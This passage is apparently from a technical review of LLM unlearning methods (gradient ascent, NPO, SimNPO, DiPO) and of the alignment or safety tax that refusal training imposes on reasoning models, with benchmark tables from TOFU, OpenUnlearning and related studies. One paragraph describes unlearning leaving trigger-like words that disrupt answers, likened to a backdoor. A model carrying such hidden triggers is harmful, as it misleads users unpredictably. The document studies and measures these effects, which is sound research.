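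$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\right]$$

The forget term makes the unwanted answers less likely. The retain loss, weighted by λ, preserves the model's other knowledge and is normally the SFT loss −log π_θ(y | x) on retained material. Unlearning is the extreme case of suppression, and its target is again a model retrained without the forget set, which usually costs too much to build.

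### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget term is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, ℓ_f = log π_θ(y | x). Minimising it is called gradient ascent, because it increases the loss that training originally decreased. The term has no lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability by a factor of 100 lowers it by 4.6, whether the probability starts at one in a hundred or one in a million.

Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on answers that are already very unlikely, where the squeezing effect does the most harm to other tokens. For a token with probability p, the gradient with respect to the token's score has size 1 − p. This gradient shrinks during ordinary training, which raises p, but under gradient ascent it grows from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.99 at p = 0.01 and stays close to 1 as p falls further.

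Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their runs the model moved rapidly away from its starting point, its general usefulness fell to zero, and it began to write gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, because the target is a retrained model, which gives fluent wrong answers about people it has never read about. A model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble it.

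### How TOFU scores forgetting

Most of the evidence comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each one. A model first learns all the pairs through fine-tuning, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Since the authors don't exist, the fine-tuning data are the only source of the facts, and training a comparison model on only the retained authors takes little compute.

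The main measure of forgetting starts from the *truth ratio*. For the question of which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, it compares a wrong answer (romance) with a reworded correct one (historical fiction):

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded correct answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

A model that knows the fact has a low truth ratio. The *forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the comparison model over the forget set. The test measures the widest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios. Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

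So a high score means that the test found no difference between the two models on these questions. This is weaker evidence when there are few questions. By the usual approximation, the two distributions can differ by about 0.30 at their widest point and still pass on the 40 questions of the 1% task, but by only about 0.10 on the 400 questions of the 10% task. Larger forget sets therefore look harder partly because the test is stricter. Like any measure of outputs, the score does not show whether the parameters still hold the facts.

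*Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three measures each on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. It falls sharply if any one of the numbers is near zero.

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with two different retain terms, and training on "I don't know" answers. On the 1% task, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after ten passes through the data. On the larger tasks, the models that forgot well became unusable. One described an author's plans as a successful series "running running running". Knowledge closer to the forget set suffered more damage. When Llama-2-7B forgot 5% of the fictional authors by gradient ascent with a retain loss, its answers about retained authors deteriorated most, its answers about real authors less, and its general knowledge hardly at all.

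### Dropping the preferred answer from DPO

Zhang and colleagues obtained a better-behaved forget term by treating every unwanted answer as the rejected half of a DPO pair with no preferred half. In the DPO loss, −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)), they delete Δ_w. Write r for the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability under the reference model, so that Δ_l = log r. Since σ(−β log r) = 1/(1 + r^β), what remains is the negative preference optimization (NPO) loss:

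$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss does have a floor, because it approaches zero as r does. Differentiating with respect to log r gives the gradient:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

For each example, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent. Only the weight in front differs. It equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and then falls:

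| r | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.5 and r = 0.01, r^β is 0.1 and the weight is 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, so it has fallen by more than four-fifths. At β = 0.1 and the same r, it has fallen by less than a quarter. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

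The ratio r covers the whole answer, so it can shrink quickly. In a 20-token answer, r reaches 0.01 when each token keeps 79% of its former probability.

Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple case, logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples, that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO therefore slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Its reference model doesn't protect other knowledge either, because it enters the loss only through the probability of the unwanted answer, so that protection has to come from the retain loss.

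### What the retain loss contributes

On Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over five random seeds, NPO without a retain loss and two versions with an added retain term achieved near-perfect forget quality on the 1% task. On the 5% task, only NPO-based methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded that threshold and kept most of the model's utility. These comparisons use each method's best epoch for forget quality, which favors methods that peak briefly. On the 1% task, gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed, while NPO plateaued.

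Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, as expected, but forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2, and then fell. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term removes particular facts, so the model produces a well-formed answer with the wrong name. A model that never saw the data does the same. The improvement therefore depends partly on how TOFU defines forgetting, because a broken model would do as well as a fluent one if the only aim were to make the original answer unlikely.

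With a larger retain weight, NPO passed the 0.05 threshold even when it had to forget 50% of the authors (weight 5) or 90% (weight 12), and utility stayed above 0.55. TOFU makes this easier by supplying a retain set that closely matches the forget set. Maini and colleagues expect that finding suitable retain data will be a separate problem outside the benchmark.

A chatbot's developer does not always want this kind of success. If asked for the novelist's address, an unlearned model that scores well on TOFU would confidently give a different address, where someone else may live.

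### SimNPO: removing the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to measuring progress against the reference model. If two facts now both have a probability of 0.009, but one started at 0.9 and the other at 0.09, their ratios r are 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.5, NPO then gives them weights of 0.18 and 0.48. The fact that the model had memorised better gets the smaller weight, although both are now equally likely. Every weight is also close to 1 at the start, so the first epoch of NPO resembles gradient ascent and can greatly reduce utility before the weights fall.

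Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the comparison with the reference model by the answer's own log-probability per token:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is an optional margin, normally zero. With γ = 0 the gradient weight is

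$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

so short answers get more of the push. Fan and colleagues had found that NPO forgot them less well: its forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the 5% forget set and 0.81 on the longer half.

On the full 5% task, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and NPO scored 0.79. Model utility fell only slightly, from 0.62 before unlearning to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO. But both models lost about half of what they could say about the authors they were supposed to remember. The ROUGE score for answers about these authors, which measures overlap with the correct text, fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and 0.47 with NPO. Model utility combines this score with others, and it barely moved partly because probability scores on real authors and world facts rose.

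### "I don't know" as the preferred answer

Another option is to complete the DPO pair with a stock refusal, so that "I don't know" is the preferred answer and the unwanted answer is the rejected one. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable with these pairs and instead used SFT on 100 versions of the refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches and found that the models also replied "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

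This leakage plausibly occurs because the same refusal fits any question, and questions about forgotten and retained authors differ in little except the name. Training a model to refuse some of them would therefore make it more likely to refuse the others, through shared parameters. In Fan and colleagues' refusal-training experiment, the ROUGE score on retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.55, while the per-token probability of the correct answers fell only from 0.99 to 0.86. A model that opens with a refusal but could still complete the correct answer would produce this pattern.

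The same thing can happen on the forget set, where it means that little has been forgotten. In a TOFU comparison in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), DPO with a retain loss left the answers it was meant to forget with a probability score of 84%, against about 10% for NPO. TOFU's probability score is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so a model can learn to refuse while the score barely changes. If an answer has 20 tokens, the first at 3% and the other 19 at 99%, the score is 83%. The model would rarely begin that answer on its own, but it would usually finish it if given the first token.

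Leakage can take forms other than refusals. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a single word from the forget set can be enough to disrupt the answer to a harmless question. This happens with preference-based methods as well as with methods that scramble internal representations. They compare the word to a backdoor trigger, because the forget term in the loss has trained the model to behave differently whenever the word appears. For example, if the novelist's street shares its name with a battle, the model's answers about the battle could get worse.

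### Distribution preference optimization

The difficulty of writing a good preferred answer led Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, to define preferences over next-token distributions instead. At each position in an answer, their method, DiPO, takes the model's highest-scoring tokens, for instance the top 5%, and makes two altered distributions. One adds a multiple α of those tokens' scores to themselves, and the other subtracts it. With three leading tokens, α = 0.5 and the rest of the vocabulary left out, the effect is as follows:

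| Token | Score | Original | Memory-enhancing | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct street | 6 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Second street | 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Third street | 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

For a forget example, the preferred distribution π_w is the flatter one and the rejected distribution π_l is the sharper one. For a retain example the roles are reversed. Let G(π) be KL(π_l ‖ π) − KL(π_w ‖ π), summed over the positions in the answer. The loss is

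$$L_{\mathrm{DiPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\pi_\theta) - G(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}))\big)\right]$$

The loss falls as the model moves towards π_w and away from π_l. Unlike NPO, it specifies where the lost probability should go. However, it doesn't single out the sensitive tokens. At most positions the leading candidates include ordinary words such as "the", and the method lowers their probability too. Qin and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the vocabulary offers so many alternatives.

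Their TOFU results compare most of the methods. Each cell gives forget quality, then model utility, averaged over five seeds at the best epoch. The original and retrained models both have a utility of 0.62.

| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.000008 / 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.000003 / 0.48 |
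| DPO + retain loss | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.0001 / 0.02 | 0.0000005 / 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| DiPO | 0.99 / 0.59 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.57 |

On the two larger tasks, NPO produces a usable model only when it is combined with the retain loss. But the retain loss does not work well with every forget term. When Qin and colleagues combined DiPO's forget half with the ordinary retain loss, utility on the 10% task rose to 0.65 but forget quality fell to 0.00003.

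DiPO's lead is less convincing on MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news articles, because it preserved knowledge there in large part by forgetting little. Its score on the retained articles fell only from 54 to 51. But its score on the articles it should have forgotten fell only from 63 to 53, while a model retrained without those articles scores 33.

### Later comparisons

The strong NPO results date from 2024, and each method since then has come with a comparison that its inventors ran. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU. In the table, "forgetting" is higher when less of the knowledge shows in the outputs, and "privacy" is higher when it is harder for an outsider to detect that the model trained on the forget set. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three columns.

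| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set instead of using a preference loss. NPO ranks low entirely because of privacy. It made the forgotten answers less likely than they would be under a model that had never seen them, which reveals that they were once in the training data.

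A developer who only wants the address withheld may not mind that the withholding is detectable. Without the privacy column, the harmonic mean of the other two columns puts gradient ascent with a retain loss first of the eight methods at 0.87, while NPO scores 0.68 and SimNPO falls to sixth at 0.48. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes produce very different orders.

Results also vary with the random seed. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) reports TOFU results on Llama 3.1 8B separately for each of five seeds. On the 5% task, NPO's forget quality ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 and SimNPO's from 0.39 to 0.99, so the gap Fan and colleagues found between 0.79 and 0.99 does not predict the result of a single run. In another setting, SimNPO ranged from 0.003, a clear failure, to 0.97.

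*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the gradients of NPO and gradient ascent and finds that NPO, the gentler method, removes the targeted data less strongly. *LUME*, a benchmark that covers both whole documents and question–answer pairs, finds that current methods don't unlearn sensitive information effectively without substantial loss of utility. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that gradient ascent, its variants and ordinary preference optimization consistently miss the forgetting threshold on TOFU, and that newer methods do better, with differing trade-offs. NPO and SimNPO are still standard points of comparison. For example, *TULIP* (2026) pairs both with the same retain loss.

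Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures used to score unlearning. They trained 30 small models that had seen the forget-set facts in various forms and 30 that had not, then checked how often each measure ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it. The truth ratio did so 95% of the time, the best of twelve measures. It was much less reliable at showing that unlearning had removed a fact, because an unlearned model's good score often vanished after brief retraining on the facts, faster than it would in a model that had never seen them.

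### Which facts resist

Every fact in TOFU enters the model in the same way and about equally often, but in pretraining data some facts appear millions of times and others once. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether frequency affects unlearning. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. They then unlearned one attribute, such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers. To check the result, they asked the question and also gave the model the start of a biography to complete.

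After gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both rare and frequent people, but accuracy on the biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent people. Someone who only asked questions would have concluded that unlearning had worked equally well on both groups. SimNPO showed a similar difference, so removing the reference model does not remove the effect of frequency. Training on "I don't know" barely affected accuracy on the biographies, which never fell below 98% for either group.

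The gap between the two tests widened as model size increased from 20 million to 210 million parameters. Larger models were better at withholding the answer to the question while still completing the biography correctly.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test with real facts on OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data are public, so that they could count how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, occurred close together. For a similar drop in utility, the model lost rare facts faster and more completely than frequent ones. It either kept answering reworded questions about frequent facts, or stopped answering them but could still judge the facts true or false about as well as before. Answers to unrelated questions also got worse, especially without worked examples in the prompt, but scores did not fall on two tests that only compare the probabilities of given options.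 A developer who checked utility with those tests alone would have missed the damage.

Maini and colleagues deliberately chose obscure, invented people because they expect deletion requests to come from private individuals who appear in only a few documents. The novelist's address may well be such a case, and these cases are easier to unlearn. Knowledge that enables harm, such as the chemistry behind a poison, is often spread across many textbooks and articles, and Krishnan and colleagues found this kind of knowledge hardest to unlearn.

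## How much knowledge and ability does alignment training cost?

Neural networks can lose old abilities while they learn new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. When alignment training causes the loss, it is called the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) with the first study of the tax. OpenAI reported a drop in InstructGPT's benchmark scores in 2022.

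Developers usually measure the tax by comparing average benchmark scores before and after training. But the average can stay level when gains in one area offset losses in another. For example, a model that forgets which prizes the novelist won but gets better at long division may have the same average score, even though it can no longer answer questions about the prizes.

### Counting answers one by one

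*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. It calls the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong *forgetting*, and the share whose answers go from wrong to right *backward transfer*. A model with 10% forgetting and 11% backward transfer gains only one percentage point in accuracy, although 21% of its answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

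On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. It then makes k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy a has guessed correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. A question goes from right to wrong by chance if the model guesses it correctly before training and gets it wrong afterwards. If the guesses before and after training are independent, the expected share of such questions is

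$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{post}}\right)$$

Corrected forgetting is the raw figure minus this share, or zero if that is negative. The correction for backward transfer is the same size.

For example, suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. Before training, the model got 20% of the questions wrong, which implies that it guessed another 6.7% correctly and knew the other 73.3%. After training it gets 30% wrong, and 30% of 6.7% is 2%. Subtracting this from raw forgetting gives corrected forgetting of 8%, or about a ninth of what the model knew. (Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this example, but their formula gives 8%.)

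The correction depends on assumptions about guessing. Two versions of the same model may well favour the same option when they don't know the answer, so fewer questions change by luck than the formula predicts, and the correction removes too much. Random sampling also adds noise unrelated to guessing, since a model can get a half-remembered fact right on one run and wrong on the next. INTELLECT-2, a model in the study that seems to have changed very little in training, still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, so differences of about a point mean little.

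### Gains and losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks covering nearly 100 subject areas. Instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests, is the training stage in their study closest to alignment. The table gives percentages of questions, corrected for guessing.

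| Model | Known before | Forgotten | Gained | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 55.1 |

The rows do not quite add up, probably because negative results count as zero. Llama's overall score rose by less than a point, but the model now gets wrong about a fifth of the questions it used to answer correctly. Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting after instruction tuning as low to moderate. It was lower in larger models, more clearly in the versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming, where it fell from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion.

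The gains were largest in mathematics, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot 4.5% of the questions and gained 15.9%. In the categories "culture" and "knowledge" it forgot about 15% and gained much less. These labels are misleading, because "culture" consists of only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and reading comprehension as well as general facts. The same model forgot 5.3% in liberal arts, which covers subjects such as history, law and geography, and 4.4% in science and technology. The high figures for culture and knowledge are therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning damages factual knowledge in general. Forgetting in these two categories also did not shrink with model size. In culture, it was 11.7% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 15.2% in the largest.

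Earlier research had suggested larger losses. One study that Harmon and colleagues survey found that models with 1 to 7 billion parameters dropped about 10 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with more forgetting in the larger models. Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to how companies train models, which is unlike the artificial sequences of tasks used in continual learning research.

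Some released models did lose a great deal. OpenMath2, which NVIDIA made by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a large set of mathematics problems, no longer correctly answered 28.8% of the questions, more than half of those the base model had gotten right. For s1.1-32B, which was trained to reason on a small set of worked examples, the figure was only 3.9%. Averaging each model's parameters from before and after training made two of three models worse and the third slightly better.

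These comparisons are between finished products. Each company's instruction tuning combines many kinds of data, and only some of it teaches the model what not to say. To measure how much knowledge and ability a model loses through suppression, researchers need a stage that trains little besides suppression.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such a stage in *Safety Tax*, using reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Learning to reason had made these models less safe. Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful test questions, while s1.1-32B, the reasoning model built on it, did so for 60.4%.

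Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, going through the data five times and adding nothing else. They compared two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, every answer has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which other researchers had produced with a DeepSeek reasoning model, the answers contain long chains of thought.

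For s1.1-32B, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The chat model had scored 40.8%, so DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by more than learning to reason had raised it. One of the benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so its contribution to the average is noisy. The next table therefore shows accuracy on GPQA, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, alongside the share of harmful answers.

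| Model | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would still score about 25%. Applying the correction for guessing, s1.1-32B really knew about 45% of the answers before DirectRefusal and 14% after it. (This assumes that the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A model that refuses or never finishes would also score badly.)

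Huang and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between safety and reasoning, because the dataset that made the models safer also did more damage to their reasoning. But the LIMO-32B results do not fit a simple trade-off. SafeChain training lowered that model's GPQA score by eight points without reducing its harmful answers at all. In one of the paper's examples, the training also damaged reasoning without making the model refuse. Asked for a particular Spanish swear word, s1.1-32B reasoned its way to the right one. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but no longer found the word.

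DeepSeek-32B lost only one point after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest the text was already familiar to it because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. But its harmful answers also fell less than those of s1.1-32B, so the loss may have been small partly because the model learned little from the training.

### Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words

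Xie and colleagues tested the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the model to be trained is first told to rewrite each chain of thought and each answer in the safety dataset in its own words. A filter restores the original text when a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. The model is then trained as usual on the resulting data.

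The experiments used s1.1-7B and three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. One, STAR-1, contains reasoning based on written safety policies, and another, R1-ACT, trains the model to assess whether a request is harmful before it responds. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, and 38.3% of its answers on three safety tests were safe.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
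|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the training answers recovered 77% of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1, with little change in safety. It also recovered about 61% for DirectRefusal on the larger s1.1-32B. So the wording of the training answers can account for most of the lost accuracy, but the share depends on the dataset.

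Rewriting may help partly because it adds variety, not only because it makes the text more familiar to the model. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same short piece of reasoning, and five passes through 1,000 copies of it could teach a model to stop thinking at length. Rewriting replaces those copies with varied text, which might help even if the new text were no more familiar than the old.

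Xie and colleagues also report that the more a model's answers had drifted from those of the original model, the more accuracy it had lost. This correlation is less informative than it seems because they measured both on mathematics problems, and a model that starts to fail at mathematics will naturally write different answers. Another of their experiments is more persuasive. They kept the number of training examples at 600 and varied the proportion that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% when all were rewritten. Individual results are uncertain, though, since a separate experiment that also went up to 600 unrewritten examples ended at 16.4% accuracy rather than 29.0%.

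In one run, safety training did not reduce reasoning accuracy. Xie and colleagues froze the model's parameters and trained a small set of added ones, a method called QLoRA, on rewritten DirectRefusal data. Safe answers rose to 98.7%, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above where it started. This is the best evidence in their study that strong suppression and full reasoning ability can go together. But it is a single run, and a strange one, because training on the original text with the same settings did not change the model's safety scores at all.

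### Which preference pairs do the damage?

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for DPO preference pairs that cause a lot of forgetting in ordinary chat models. They used Anthropic's data on human judgements about helpful and harmless answers.

One warning sign is the *reference margin*, which compares how likely the reference model finds the two answers, per token:

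$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

When the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred answer, so training on the pair changes the parameters without teaching the model much. A large negative margin requires bigger changes, because training has to overturn a strong preference for the rejected answer. The DPO loss initially gives every pair the same weight, regardless of its margin.

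A large difference in length is also a risk. Let u_w and u_l be the average changes in log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers, and let n_w and n_l be their lengths. The gap that DPO tries to widen is then

$$\Delta_w - \Delta_l = \frac{u_w + u_l}{2}\,(n_w - n_l) + (u_w - u_l)\,\frac{n_w + n_l}{2}$$

Only the last product reflects a preference for one answer's wording over the other's. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. Raising the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01 widens the gap by 1.5, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the rejected answer is the longer one, making every token less likely also widens the gap, which is another way the loss can improve while good text loses probability.

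To test these predictions, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by each kind of risk, split them into fifths, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. "Lost" is the drop in the average score on five general benchmarks. "Gained" is the rise in the share of unseen pairs where the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Both are in percentage points.

| Fifth of the data | Sorted by margin: lost | gained | Sorted by length difference: lost | gained |
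|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 |

The amount of training data was the same in every row, but the model lost over 40 times as much general ability when trained on the fifth with the riskiest margins as when trained on the safest fifth. It also learned only roughly half as much about human preferences. If learning the preferences had caused the forgetting, the fifths with the largest preference gains should also have had the largest losses in general ability.

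Kim and colleagues then combined the two signs with a third, the vocabulary overlap between a pair and the general benchmarks. This overlap mainly predicted small gains. They trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. Each cell below gives points lost, then points gained.

| Training data | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
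| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| Selected 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the reduction in forgetting comes from training on less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved between 58% and 97% of the reduction achieved with the selected 5%. Selection mattered more for the gains, which fell with random pairs but not with selected ones.

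Kim and colleagues tuned their method separately for each model, using held-out questions from the same five benchmarks, so it may be worse at protecting abilities those benchmarks don't test. Their measure of alignment is also indirect, because a model can rank a harmless answer above a harmful one and still write something harmful when a user asks.

### Training on reasoning at the same time

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of reasoning ability mainly to a conflict between the goals of safety and reasoning. Let g_s be the direction of parameter change that improves safety and g_r the direction that improves reasoning. A small safety step with learning rate η changes the reasoning score by approximately η⟨g_s, g_r⟩. The score falls only when this inner product is negative, meaning that the two directions partly oppose each other. On this account, a safety step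 need not reduce reasoning ability, and unfamiliar text is harmful only if it produces opposing directions.

The method starts with a short round of SFT on 100 prompts, followed by GRPO on a mixture of harmful, harmless and reasoning prompts. For harmful prompts, an AI grader gives separate rewards for recognising the danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. When a safety update conflicts with reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part of the update, a technique called gradient projection.

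| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Safety: before | after | General ability: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of safe answers on a test of risky requests rose from 94.6% to 98.8%.

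The method lowered the 7B model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Sun and colleagues say that the method does not compromise general reasoning, but their averages obscure this loss. Small gains on other tests kept the 7B model's average within a point of its original value. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench was even lower without the reasoning prompts (30.1%) or without gradient projection (32.5%).

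Practice on reasoning problems can raise scores as well as protect them. If a model's reasoning score is unchanged after training on both safety and reasoning prompts, the safety training might have had no effect on it, or might have lowered it while the practice made up the difference. To tell which, one could train a copy of the model on the reasoning prompts alone for the same number of steps and compare the two models' scores.

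### How much of the cost is due to suppression?

The largest reported losses in knowledge and ability come mostly from how researchers trained the models. When Xie and colleagues rewrote DirectRefusal, they prevented about three-quarters of the accuracy loss, and the model still refused nearly everything it should. Kim and colleagues found that the preference pairs that did the most damage were those the model learned least from. Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain reduced its abilities without making it safer.

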